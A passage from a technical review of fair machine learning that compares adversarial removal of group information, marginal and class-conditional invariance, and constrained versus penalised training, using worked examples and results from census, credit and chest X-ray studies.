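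The kind of adversary matters as well. Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025), in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, point out that adversarial training typically protects only against the class of functions used as the adversary. If two groups are equally common, the best possible attacker has accuracy

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1+d_{\mathrm{TV}})$$

where $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the total variation distance between the groups' representations, is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Any real attacker therefore gives a lower limit on the distance. An accuracy of 59.7% means that $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is at least $2\times0.597-1\approx0.19$, whereas the adversary's 49% would suggest that it is about zero. Like the best adversary's score in LAFTR, this distance limits the demographic parity gap of any classifier built on the representation.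 The attacker is itself such a classifier, with a gap of 19 percentage points.

A linear attacker can be just as misleading. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) used a mathematical procedure instead of an adversary to erase the sex, race and age information that a linear model could extract from chest X-ray representations. They measured what was left by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen case of one kind above a randomly chosen case of the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. With one of their image encoders, a linear model and a small neural network both had an AUROC of 0.998 for sex before erasure. Afterward, the linear model's fell to 0.683, but the neural network's fell only to 0.994.

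Adversarial training can leave group information in a classifier. Parikh and colleagues trained chest X-ray classifiers against an adversary that predicted sex, using eight adversarial strengths and five seeds. New attackers could still identify sex with an AUROC of about 0.95, compared with 0.98 after ordinary training. Yet the equalised odds gap for detecting edema (fluid in the lungs) was only 0.033, so a small gap between groups does not show that the information is gone. In a single-seed trial, an ensemble of adversaries removed more of the information. Across its three settings, the AUROC for sex was between 0.52 and 0.77, but the AUROC for edema fell from 0.84 to between 0.81 and 0.83.

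### The price of equal positive rates

Suppose that removal succeeds completely, so that a classifier gives positive predictions at the same rate $p$ in both groups. Let $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ be the groups' shares of positive labels, and $e_0$ and $e_1$ their error rates. If 60% of a group has positive labels and 40% receives positive predictions, at least 20% of the group must be misclassified. In general, $e_a\ge|\pi_a-p|$. Adding the two groups gives

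$$e_0+e_1\;\ge\;|\pi_0-p|+|p-\pi_1|\;\ge\;|\pi_0-\pi_1|$$

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove this bound for every classifier that satisfies demographic parity, however it was trained. It follows that at least one group has an error rate of half the difference in base rates or more. With base rates of 60% and 20%, the lowest possible errors are:

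| Positive predictions in both groups | Error in group 0 | Error in group 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 40% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 20% | 40% | 0% | 40% |

The middle row is best for the worst-served group, but training that minimises average error may not produce it. If group 0 makes up 90% of the population, the top row has an average error of 4%, against 20% for the middle row. In the top row, all the error caused by parity falls on group 1.

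Under partial parity, where the two groups' positive prediction rates still differ by $\Delta_{\mathrm{DP}}$, the lower bound on the sum of their error rates falls to $|\pi_0-\pi_1|-\Delta_{\mathrm{DP}}$. This bound does not prove that parity raises either group's error, because ordinary classifiers often have error rates that sum to more than the bound. If the base rates are equal, the bound allows zero error.

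Zhao and Gordon's experiment on Adult shows what happened in practice. The base rates for men and women differ by 19.7 percentage points, and the two error rates already added up to 27.5% with ordinary training. Zhao and Gordon then added an adversary that read the last hidden layer. Each group's error rate follows from the sums and differences that they report:

| Adversarial weight | Men's error | Women's error | Demographic parity gap |
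|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 8.0% | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 19.6% | 9.0% | 11.3 points |
| 50 | 23.6% | 12.4% | 2.8 points |

At a weight of 5, the parity gap was already down to 3.2 points, with error rates of about 20% for men and 9.5% for women. Raising the weight to 50 narrowed the gap by only another 0.4 points and raised each group's error rate by at least about three points. Men's error rate, again the higher of the two, did not fall at any weight.

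Zhao and Gordon also prove that the difference between two groups' error rates is at most the sum of the noise in their labels, the distance between their representations, and the disagreement between the best decision rules for each group. Bringing the representations closer together therefore lowers this limit, and can make error rates more equal if one rule suits both groups. In the Adult experiment, however, the difference between men's and women's error rates barely changed, from 11.5 points with no adversary to 11.2 at the highest weight.

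### Marginal and class-conditional invariance

Demographic parity is the consequence of one particular kind of removal. Write $Z$ for the representation. Marginal invariance and class-conditional invariance require, respectively,

$$P(Z\mid A=0)=P(Z\mid A=1)$$

$$P(Z\mid A=0,Y=y)=P(Z\mid A=1,Y=y)\quad\text{for each } y$$

A prediction computed only from $Z$ inherits whichever equality holds, which is why the first implies demographic parity and the second equalised odds.

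The two conflict when base rates differ, because a representation that predicts the label well then also helps predict the group. For example, the base rates might again be 60% and 20%, and the representation might be a single yes-or-no feature that is "yes" for 80% of people with positive labels and 20% of people with negative labels, in both groups. Class-conditional invariance holds, and a classifier that follows the feature errs on 20% of each group. But the feature is "yes" for 56% of group 0 and 32% of group 1. With groups of equal size, an attacker could guess the group with 62% accuracy, even though the feature carries no information about the group beyond what the label explains.

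To achieve marginal invariance, a developer could randomly change some of group 0's "yes" answers to "no" and some of group 1's "no" answers to "yes" until the feature is "yes" for 44% of each group. The attacker could then do no better than guess group membership, but errors would rise in both groups, from 20% to about 29% in group 0 and 31% in group 1. The true positive rates, previously 80% in both groups, would become 63% and 84%, violating equalised odds.

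Class-conditional invariance avoids this, but it has costs of its own. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a disease that tends to be more severe in one group. Among patients who have the disease, severity then helps to predict the group, so the condition forces the encoder to give patients with different severity the same representation. Class-conditional invariance also rules out calibration within each group except in special cases. (A model is calibrated if, among people to whom it gives a 30% risk, about 30% have the condition.)

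Class-conditional invariance still holds when the outcome becomes more or less common in a group, provided that cases with the same label and group look the same as before. Marginal invariance is lost, because a change in base rates changes the mix of positive and negative cases in each group. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal base rates and tested them on data with very different ones. The demographic parity gap of the marginal models grew from 0.02 to 0.19, while the equalised odds gap of the class-conditional models stayed small, at 0.05 before and 0.03 after.

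### Near-complete removal in practice

Parikh and colleagues (September 2026) measured both kinds of invariance on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. The tabular datasets were a Dutch census, US communities and their crime rates, Taiwanese credit records, Adult, and COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants. The X-ray tasks were to detect edema and an enlarged heart in CheXpert. They did 60 runs on the X-ray tasks and 1,800 on the tabular datasets, the latter covering four sets of base rates, seven strengths of invariance, three seeds, and variations in the model and its input features.

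Because adversaries had left so much group information in the X-ray models, the main experiments used fair normalising flows. A normalising flow is a reversible network that turns data into a distribution whose density can be calculated exactly. Each group gets its own flow, and training makes the resulting distributions more alike. Because the densities are known, developers can calculate how well any attacker could predict a person's group without training one. Sinigaglia and colleagues note the drawback that the system needs a separate flow for every group and must know each person's group when it makes a prediction. A developer who removed group information to avoid using it would therefore still have to collect it.

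The main results come from data in which Parikh and colleagues removed half of the positive cases from the group that had fewer of them. In Adult, this left high incomes for 6% of women and 31% of men. In the Dutch census, where the task is to predict a high-level occupation, it left 20% of women and 62% of men with positive labels. The results at the strongest setting, averaged over three seeds, were:

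| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Task AUROC | Attacker's AUROC for sex | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Adult, marginal | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Adult, class-conditional | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Dutch, ordinary | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Dutch, marginal | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
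| Dutch, class-conditional | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

The Dutch results are the clearest case of removing group information creating a new inequality. The ordinary classifier had nearly equal error rates for men and women with the same true label. Marginal invariance achieved demographic parity but widened the equalised odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31. Average error doubled from 18% to 36%, so the worse-served sex must have had an error rate of at least 36%. Class-conditional invariance changed little because the error rates it equalises were already nearly equal.

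The conclusions for Adult depend more on details such as the decision threshold, which was tuned on validation data for these figures. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the comparison reverses, with an equalised odds gap of 0.39 for ordinary training and 0.06 for marginal invariance. Parikh and colleagues explain that the marginal model then predicts few positives for anyone, so the gap shrinks without the predictions becoming more useful. The class-conditional result is also uncertain, because an appendix listing individual runs under the same conditions gives equalised odds gaps of 0.41, 0.41 and 0.48, whereas the average in the main results is 0.08. For the Dutch data, the appendix gives class-conditional gaps of 0.06 to 0.07, slightly worse than ordinary training. The marginal results in the appendix agree with the main results, so the evidence that marginal invariance does harm is stronger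 than the evidence that class-conditional invariance helps.

Across the five tabular datasets, marginal invariance reduced task AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19. It widened the equalised odds gap on four and narrowed it on COMPAS, from 0.15 to 0.11. The parity bound held in every evaluation, though actual errors could be far above it. With the Dutch census's natural base rates, which differ by about 30 points between men and women, the two groups' error rates under marginal invariance summed to 70%.

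Marginal invariance did less damage in the X-ray results. The strongest marginal setting reduced the AUROC for either condition by only about 0.01, and the equalised odds gap fell from 0.10 to 0.05 for edema and from 0.09 to 0.05 for an enlarged heart. Class-conditional invariance reduced the gaps to 0.02 and 0.01. The damage from marginal invariance was probably smaller partly because removal was less complete, with attackers still reaching AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.64 for sex. The base rates also differed by about 10 points or less. Even this much removal distorted the predicted risks. For edema, the strongest marginal setting overestimated women's risk by 6.9 percentage points on average and underestimated men's by 3.2, whereas ordinary training was within 1.3 points for both.

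### Why the test data matter

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) give a more general argument against removing group information that does not depend on base rates. They divide the input into features caused by the condition to be predicted, such as a skin lesion, and features caused by the sensitive attribute, such as skin pigmentation. They call data unbiased if pigmentation adds nothing to the prediction once the lesion is known. Their argument about marginal invariance has four steps.

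1. A well-trained ordinary model uses the features that help to predict the label and ignores the rest.
2. Removal can therefore have an effect only if pigmentation helps to predict the label in the training data. Otherwise the model would have ignored it already.
3. Removal can be harmless only if pigmentation does not help to predict the label in the test data. Otherwise the model loses something useful.
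4. If the training and test data come from the same distribution, pigmentation cannot both help and not help, so removal is either without effect or harmful.

The argument's first step is the weakest because it assumes unlimited data. With few examples, an ordinary model may learn an accidental link between pigmentation and disease, and removing group information might then improve accuracy by preventing the model from using that link. Jones and colleagues concede this but doubt that it matters for large models trained on large datasets. It may matter more for a small subgroup, since a large dataset can still contain few of its members. The argument also concerns predictive information over the whole population, so it does not strictly exclude a model that is worse on average but better for one group.

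Jones and colleagues measured each group's accuracy directly in 660 training runs, which covered five medical image datasets and 11 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. When training and test data came from the same distribution, adversarial removal lowered accuracy or left it about the same for both groups in all 11 combinations. Accuracy fell most where the attribute was hardest to predict from the images. The researchers suggest that group features are more entangled with disease features in these cases, so an encoder cannot remove the group features without damaging the disease features.

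Removing group information may help if group and label are linked in training but not when the model is used. To test this, Jones and colleagues damaged one group's training data in three ways and kept the test data intact. They blurred half of the group's images of diseased patients, deleted half, or labelled half as healthy. Removal improved the affected group's accuracy only when images were blurred and the group attribute was easy to read from the image. With deleted or mislabelled images it helped little, and where the attribute was hard to read it lowered accuracy for both groups. A class-conditional method from *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) showed the same pattern.

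Removal therefore works only under narrow conditions, and a developer may not be able to tell whether they hold. The link between bird and background in Waterbirds counts as a difference in base rates, as in the experiment with deleted cases, so removal may not be suitable even for a plainly spurious correlation. Showing that removal works also requires test data without the bias, and Jones and colleagues observe that anyone who had such data could train on it and would not need the method.

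### The case for partial removal

Defenders of removal can accept most of this and still argue for a weaker form of removal. An ordinary network may encode much more about a group than its task requires and use the extra information as a shortcut. Wang and colleagues found that balancing the data does not prevent this. When they trained a model on photographs in which each activity had as many men as women, its predictions still revealed gender 21.6 percentage points more often than true labels with random errors did. The gap was about the same without balancing (20.5 points). They suggest that unlabelled features are the cause. If children often appear in pictures of cooking, and more often with women than with men, a model can learn to associate children with cooking and so predict cooking too often for women. Developers cannot balance a feature that is not recorded, but an adversary can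 discourage the network from using it. Across object and activity recognition, adversarial training cut the gap by 53% to 67% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points.

Parikh and colleagues, despite their criticism of invariance, agree that reducing unnecessarily strong encoding is desirable. They suggest that removal methods may have looked successful in earlier studies because they failed to remove everything, and so acted as a mild form of regularisation. Their own X-ray results fit this explanation. These are the figures for edema under marginal invariance:

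| Strength of invariance | Task AUROC | Attacker's AUROC for sex | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.839 | 0.978 | 0.102 |
| 0.05 | 0.835 | 0.693 | 0.088 |
| 0.50 | 0.835 | 0.631 | 0.019 |
| 0.95 | 0.830 | 0.623 | 0.048 |

The middle setting had the smallest gap, and the enlarged-heart task showed the same pattern, with gaps of 0.092, 0.070, 0.010 and 0.051. But a moderate strength does not always narrow the gap, since on Adult, marginal invariance had a larger equalised odds gap than ordinary training at every strength Parikh and colleagues tried.

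Askari and Golnari provide evidence that partly removing group information can narrow the gap for a poorly served group. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with disease whom a classifier labels healthy. With one image encoder, the rate for patients under 40 was 16.7 percentage points higher than for the largest age group, and erasing linear information about sex, race and age cut this gap to 5.4 points. With a second encoder, erasure cut the gap from 13.6 to 10.1 points. The first encoder, which improved more, also lost more of its age information. Erasure reduced diagnostic AUROC by about 0.02 with the first encoder and 0.01 with the second.

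These are differences from the largest age group, so they would also shrink if that group's underdiagnosis rose. The experiment used three seeds and one dataset, and the erasure procedure was fitted on all the patients, including those in the test set, which a developer could not do for future patients. Erasure also changed which patients were at a disadvantage. With the first encoder, the underdiagnosis rate for people aged 80 and over went from 2.7 points below the largest age group's to 3.5 points above it.

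## Training under fairness constraints and penalties

Removing group information is an indirect way to change how a classifier treats different groups. Constrained training is more direct. It looks for the model with the lowest average loss among those that keep differences in subgroup losses or rates within a chosen limit $\delta$. For losses and $m$ subgroups, Kliachkin and colleagues write the problem as

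$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad -\delta\le L_g(\theta)-\frac1m\sum_{h=1}^m L_h(\theta)\le\delta\;\text{ for every subgroup } g$$

A model can meet such a limit by doing worse on the better-served groups, but developers can also constrain each group's accuracy directly. In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) describe a "minimum accuracy" constraint, which sets a floor for every group, and a "not worse off" constraint, which keeps each group's accuracy at or above the existing classifier's. They point out that if some groups are much harder to classify than others, a useless classifier may be the only one that treats all groups equally.

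The wording of a constraint matters too. If a developer requires each group's false positive rate to be at most 125% of the overall rate, training can loosen the limit by raising the overall rate. Cotter and colleagues found that a fixed margin, such as five percentage points, tends to give more reasonable results.

### Multipliers and the model

The usual way to solve such a problem is to give each constraint a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge0$, a weight that training adjusts. A toy example shows how. A model has one parameter, $\theta$. Group A supplies 80% of the data and has loss $L_A=\theta^2$, while group B supplies 20% and has loss $L_B=(\theta-1)^2$. Ordinary training settles at $\theta=0.2$, with losses of 0.04 for A and 0.64 for B. The developer wants B's loss to exceed A's by at most 0.2, so the combined function, the Lagrangian, is

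$$\mathcal L(\theta,\lambda)=0.8L_A+0.2L_B+\lambda\,(L_B-L_A-0.2)$$

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe a simple algorithm that alternates between raising this function through $\lambda$ and lowering it through $\theta$. With both step sizes at 0.25, training from $\theta=0.2$ and $\lambda=0$ begins like this:

1. The gap between the losses is 0.60, which breaks the limit by 0.40. The multiplier rises by $0.25\times0.40$, to 0.10.
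2. The slope of the Lagrangian in $\theta$ is $2\theta-0.4-2\lambda=-0.2$. The parameter therefore rises by $0.25\times0.2$, to 0.25.

Repeating the two steps gives:

| Round | $\lambda$ | $\theta$ | A's loss | B's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
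| 4 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

By round 4 the gap is just inside the limit, so the multiplier starts to fall. It settles at 0.20, with $\theta=0.40$. B's loss has dropped from 0.64 to 0.36, while A's has risen from 0.04 to 0.16 and the average from 0.16 to 0.20.

In the Lagrangian, the loss for group A has weight $0.8-\lambda$ and the loss for group B has weight $0.2+\lambda$. At the solution, these weights are 0.6 and 0.4, compared with population shares of 0.8 and 0.2. Constraining the difference in losses therefore amounts to reweighting the groups, where training determines the weights.

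The procedure resembles a game in which one player chooses $\theta$ to make the Lagrangian small and an opponent chooses $\lambda$ to make it large. If a model breaks the constraint, the opponent can raise the Lagrangian without limit, so the first player must eventually choose a model that meets it. When the losses and constraints are convex, the game generally has an equilibrium, where neither player would want to change their choice. For neural networks they are not convex, and Cotter and colleagues show that an equilibrium may not exist. Training can then swing between different models indefinitely. If a multiplier instead keeps growing, Ramirez and colleagues say that often no model can satisfy the constraint.

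### A series of weighted problems

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, use the game to turn fair classification into a series of ordinary training problems. Their method works with any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples:

1. The current multipliers set a surcharge or discount on positive predictions for each group.
2. The learning algorithm finds the classifier with the lowest total cost.
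3. The method measures how far this classifier breaks each constraint and raises the multipliers of the broken ones.
4. After enough rounds, the method returns the whole collection of classifiers. For each new case, it picks one of them at random and uses its prediction.

Suppose the goal is demographic parity on Adult, where about two thirds of the people are men, and a wrong prediction normally has a loss of 1. The multipliers might add 0.1 to the loss for each positive prediction for a man and subtract 0.2 for a woman. For a high-earning woman, the right prediction now has a loss of −0.2 and the wrong one a loss of 1, so the learning algorithm treats her as an example with a weight of 1.2. Similarly, low-earning women get a weight of 0.8, high-earning men 0.9 and low-earning men 1.1. If the amount subtracted for women exceeded 1, a positive prediction would have the lower loss even for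 a low-earning woman, and the algorithm would have to treat her label as positive.

Choosing randomly between classifiers can improve the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Suppose only three classifiers are available. The first has 10% error and a gap between groups of 20 percentage points, the second has 15% error and a gap of 8 points, and the third has 16% error and no gap. If the gap can be at most 10 points, the best single classifier is the second. Tossing a coin to choose between the first and third gives an average error of 13% and an average gap of 10 points. However, two identical applicants can then receive different decisions.

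For developers who prefer a single classifier, Agarwal and colleagues propose training one classifier for each of many fixed multiplier values and choosing the one with the best trade-off. This is practical for two groups, but with four groups the search has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds.

The main method was tested on Adult, COMPAS, law school records and the Dutch census, with logistic regression and decision trees as classifiers. It generally matched or beat earlier methods, including the separate thresholds of Hardt and colleagues. Most methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, though error rose more on the Dutch census. The comparison measures overall error and the size of the violation, so it does not show whether the worst-served group benefited. A proof shows that the method comes close to the lowest possible training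 error under the constraints, but it assumes that the learning algorithm finds the best classifier in every round, which cannot be guaranteed for a neural network.

### Why error rates need a stand-in

Neural networks learn from gradients, but the gradient of an error rate is zero almost everywhere, so it gives no direction for updating the parameters. The error rate changes only when someone's score crosses the decision threshold, and then it jumps. If a small change in the parameters moves an applicant's score from 0.30 to 0.31, for example, the decision is still "no" and the error rate stays the same.

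The common solution is to replace the yes-or-no decision with a smooth function of the score. But a model can satisfy the smooth version of a constraint and violate the real one. For example, three people in one group might have scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, and three in another 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. The average score is 0.5 in both groups, but with a threshold of 0.5 the first group gets two positive predictions and the second gets one.

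Cotter and colleagues noticed that only the model's update needs a gradient. The multiplier's update needs only the size of the violation, which a program can find by counting. They therefore use the smooth stand-in to update the model and the true rates to update the multipliers. If the stand-in understates the violation, the multiplier keeps growing until the true rates meet the limit. The two players now have different objectives, so the usual theory of the game no longer applies. Cotter and colleagues prove a new guarantee for a randomised classifier, again assuming that each training problem can be solved almost perfectly, and show that with $m$ constraints the classifier needs to choose among at most $m+1$ models.

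One of their experiments used a Google task, deciding whether two business listings describe the same business. The classifier had to find at least 95% of the true matches in each of 16 countries, among other constraints. The results for their randomised classifiers were:

| Training | Error, training data | Error, test data | Worst violation, training data | Worst violation, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
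| Ordinary | 12.2% | 15.2% | 17.3 points | 23.6 points |
| Smooth stand-in for both steps | 24.1% | 25.4% | 0 | 2.8 points |
| Stand-in for the model's step only | 17.5% | 19.8% | 0 | 9.0 points |

Using true rates for the multipliers met the same constraints in training with far fewer errors. The stand-in had been stricter than necessary. On test data, however, the extra strictness acted as a safety margin, so the better method depends on how much a violation matters. Across all seven of their datasets, Cotter and colleagues found that this strictness had less effect than they had expected.

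### FairGrad and negative weights

Maheshwari and Perrot (2022), in *FairGrad*, keep this division of labour but train a single model without random choice. They rewrite the Lagrangian as a weighted sum of the groups' error rates, so that the whole method reduces to changing each group's weight on the gradient. The weight of group $k$ is

$$w_k=p_k+\sum_j C_j^{k}\lambda_j$$

where $p_k$ is the group's share of the data and the constants $C_j^k$ depend on the fairness criterion. After each batch, every multiplier moves by a small rate times the group's advantage, which for accuracy parity is the overall error rate minus the group's own. (A multiplier can be negative here because the constraint is an equality.) The model then takes an ordinary gradient step on the weighted cross-entropy loss.

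In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the large group's error rate is 3.5 points below the overall rate, and the small group's is 31.5 points above it. At the recommended rate of 0.01, one update moves the weights from 0.900 and 0.100 to 0.897 and 0.103. If the errors stayed the same for 100 updates, the weights would reach 0.61 and 0.39.

Unlike most reweighting methods, FairGrad allows negative weights, so more errors on a group can improve the training objective. In the toy example, suppose that group B is harder to predict, so that its loss is $(\theta-1)^2+1.5$. The best model for B has $\theta=1$ and gives losses of 1.00 for A and 1.50 for B, a gap of 0.50. To reduce the gap to 0.20, training has to continue to $\theta=1.15$, where the weights are −0.15 for A and 1.15 for B. The losses there are 1.32 and 1.52, both higher than at $\theta=1$.

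Maheshwari and Perrot prove that accuracy parity requires negative weights whenever some model with unequal group accuracies has a lower worst-group error than the most accurate model with equal ones. In that situation, enforcing parity gives the worst-served group lower accuracy than it could have had. A weight that turns negative is therefore a useful warning of this levelling down. Both authors make this connection and suggest relaxing strict equality as a partial remedy.

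In their experiments, FairGrad usually achieved smaller gaps than the alternatives with slightly lower accuracy, but no method was consistently best. They also used it to adjust an existing image network that predicted gender from faces. The average deviation from demographic parity between races fell from 0.045 to 0.011, and accuracy fell from 86.9% to 84.0%. When the network predicted age under equalised odds, the average deviation fell from 0.084 to 0.051 and accuracy from 68.7% to 64.9%.

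### The case against fixed penalties

Many developers use a penalty instead of a constraint, with a weight $c$ that stays fixed during training. This is the Lagrangian method with the multiplier's step size set to zero. In the original toy example, a penalty of $c(L_B-L_A)$ with a weight between 0 and 0.3 produces a gap of $0.6-2c$. A weight of 0.2 gives the developer's target gap of 0.2, but a developer who didn't already know that weight would have to find it by trial and error.

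Ramirez and colleagues argue that penalties are usually the wrong default when a requirement is not negotiable. One reason is that, for non-convex problems, there may be no penalty weight that leads to the best model within the limit. The three classifiers above illustrate this. If the penalty is less than 0.3 points of error per point of gap, training selects the classifier with 10% error, and if it is more, the one with 16%. No weight selects the classifier with 15% error, although it is the best single model that meets the limit. Simple multiplier training can also fail in such cases by oscillating. Ramirez and colleagues prevent this in a small example by making the multiplier respond to the current violation as well as to the running total.

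They also argue that penalty weights are slow to tune, because a weight has no clear meaning by itself and each trial takes a full training run. In one experiment, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers, spread over six orders of magnitude, as penalty weights and as step sizes for a multiplier. Fifteen of the step sizes brought the average within a percentage point of the target, but none of the penalty weights did. The constrained model had 84% accuracy at the target, while the penalised model closest to the target met the requirement with only 74% accuracy. The task did not involve fairness, and they concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well have found a suitable penalty weight.

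Finally, they argue that constraints make developers more accountable. An outsider can check whether a classifier meets a constraint such as "the groups' error rates differ by at most two points." A penalty weight sets no such limit, so a developer can relax the requirement by lowering the weight and describe the change as routine tuning.

The case for constraints has limits, most of which Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge. A penalty suits a goal that a developer is willing to trade against accuracy, and moderate tuning often gives acceptable results. Constrained training can oscillate, and the methods that stabilise it have their own settings to tune. Training time is a weaker objection, since multipliers added only about 2% to 5% per run in tests by Ramirez and colleagues.

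### Three algorithms on census data

Kliachkin and colleagues compared recent algorithms for neural networks, where both the loss and the constraints must be estimated from small batches. The three main ones work as follows.

At each step, **Stochastic Ghost** approximates the loss and constraints with linear functions near the current parameters. It then solves a small optimisation problem to find the direction that minimises the approximate loss plus a penalty on large moves, while keeping the approximate constraints within a temporary limit loose enough that a solution always exists. Because a solution based on a small batch is biased, the algorithm also draws a larger batch of random size and solves the problem on the full batch and on each half. It combines the solutions to correct the bias, then moves the parameters in the resulting direction, using a step size that gradually shrinks.

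The **smoothed augmented Lagrangian** method starts each iteration by raising or lowering the multiplier according to the estimated violation. It then updates the parameters with a gradient step on the Lagrangian plus two extra terms, one that grows with the square of the violation and one that grows with the parameters' distance from a slowly moving reference copy. Finally, it moves the reference copy part of the way towards the new parameters. The extra terms dampen swings, and the algorithm can work with very small batches.

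The **switching subgradient** algorithm estimates the violation on a batch and compares it with a tolerance that shrinks over time. If the violation is below the tolerance, the algorithm takes a step to lower the loss. Otherwise, it takes a step to reduce the violation. It uses no multipliers. It picks the final model at random from those produced in the later steps.

The main test used ACSIncome data for 17,917 people in Oklahoma, with race divided into white and non-white and removed from the inputs. The constraint allowed the two groups' losses to differ by at most 0.005. The researchers ran each algorithm ten times and also tested ordinary training, a penalty from a software library called Fairret, and the augmented Lagrangian without the reference copy. The separation gap measures departures from equalised odds. It averages how far each group's rate of positive predictions lies from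 the mean of the two groups, among people with the same true label, so it is half the average difference between the groups. The test results, with standard deviations over the ten runs, were:

| Training | Test error | Separation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.9% ± 1.9 | 0.155 ± 0.015 |
| Fairret penalty | 21.1% ± 1.9 | 0.141 ± 0.028 |
| Stochastic ghost | 23.9% ± 2.0 | 0.123 ± 0.059 |
| Augmented Lagrangian, unsmoothed | 24.4% ± 0.7 | 0.114 ± 0.014 |
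| Augmented Lagrangian, smoothed | 22.3% ± 1.3 | 0.108 ± 0.018 |
| Switching subgradient | 21.2% ± 2.0 | 0.168 ± 0.036 |

The smoothed augmented Lagrangian had the best combination of gap and error. Its gap was about 30% smaller than with ordinary training, and its error was 1.4 points higher, which is about as much as the error varied between runs. Stochastic ghost also had a smaller average gap than ordinary training, but its results varied so much that the improvement is uncertain. The published tables do not give the error rate for either racial group, so it is unclear whether the smaller gap came from better predictions for non-white people or worse ones for white people.

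The switching subgradient result shows that equal losses do not guarantee equal error rates. Kliachkin and colleagues give conflicting explanations of it, saying in one place that the algorithm satisfied the constraint best and in another that it favoured lowering the loss. Their validation figures support the first explanation. The two groups' losses were nearly equal, but the overall loss was 0.567, compared with 0.406 for ordinary training. Many scores stayed near the middle of the range, where predictions on either side of the threshold have similar, mediocre losses, so the groups' losses could match even though the decisions still differed by race.

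A further test, on ACSIncome data for Virginia, bears on the dispute over penalties. The subgroups were five categories of marital status, and no subgroup's loss could differ from the mean by more than 0.05. On validation data, averaged over five runs, the results were:

| Training | Loss | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.432 | 0.075 |
| Penalty, weight 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.030 |
| Penalty, weight 0.4 | 0.512 | 0.001 |
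| Penalty, weight 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.000 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian, four settings | 0.530 to 0.542 | 0.000 |

As Ramirez and colleagues would predict, the penalty was sensitive to its weight, while fivefold changes in the augmented Lagrangian's step sizes made little difference. Constrained training therefore needed less tuning in this test, but the penalty with a weight of 0.4 had a lower loss than any of the four constrained settings, with almost no constraint violation.

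Kliachkin and colleagues found no algorithm with a proof of convergence for the full problem. Most of the proofs they reviewed assume that constraints can be calculated exactly or that functions have no kinks. But common neural networks have kinks, and large datasets force developers to estimate constraints from samples. The smoothed augmented Lagrangian has a proof only for linear constraints. The proof for the switching method allows kinks but limits how far the functions can depart from convexity. The guarantees of Agarwal and colleagues and Cotter and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that each training problem can be solved. In practice, a developer has to check whether the finished model meets its constraints.

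### Constraints that fail on new data

That check needs data not used in training. A constraint limits differences in the training sample, where a small subgroup's rates can be far from its rates in the population. Agarwal and colleagues prove bounds in which the possible violation on new data typically shrinks with the square root of the group's number of training examples, so a group with a hundredth of the examples can have a violation ten times as large. For equalised odds, each rate is calculated only from group members with the same true label, so the relevant samples are even smaller.

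Cotter and colleagues saw this happen on Adult. They required the true positive rate for Black people, white people, women and men to be at least 95% of the overall rate. There were only 345 high-earning Black people in the training data, 42 in the validation data and 179 in the test data. If the true rate were 60%, chance would typically shift the measured rate by about 3 points in training, 8 in validation and 4 in testing. The randomised classifier with the theoretical guarantee reduced the worst violation from 8.0 to 1.8 points in training and from 6.0 to 0.2 in validation, but on the test data the violation was 5.6 points, the same as with ordinary training. Several simpler versions of the method met the limit or came within a point of it, but the developers could not have known from the validation data which version would work.

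A constraint can still help when a classifier violates it on new data. In the business-listing task, the constrained classifier had zero violation in training and 9.0 points in testing, compared with 23.6 points in testing for ordinary training. Violations on new data shrink with more training data. On a Google task with almost 1.3 million training examples, the same kind of classifier met its constraints exactly in training and violated them by only 1.3 points in testing.

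Penalties can also fail to keep a model fair on new data. In the Virginia experiment, the penalised model met every limit on the training data but eventually exceeded the limit for divorced people on the test data. Maheshwari and Perrot warn that FairGrad may produce a model that is fair only on the training set when groups have few examples.

Constrained training can fail in another way with large neural networks, because they can fit their training data almost perfectly, as they did on Waterbirds under ordinary training. Every subgroup's training loss is then close to zero, so the differences between these losses are too. A constraint on those differences is already satisfied, its multiplier falls to zero, and training continues as if there were no constraint, however large the gap on new data. Measuring the constraint on separate data would reveal the gap, but would take training examples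 away from a subgroup that may have few.

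## Minimising the worst subgroup's loss directly

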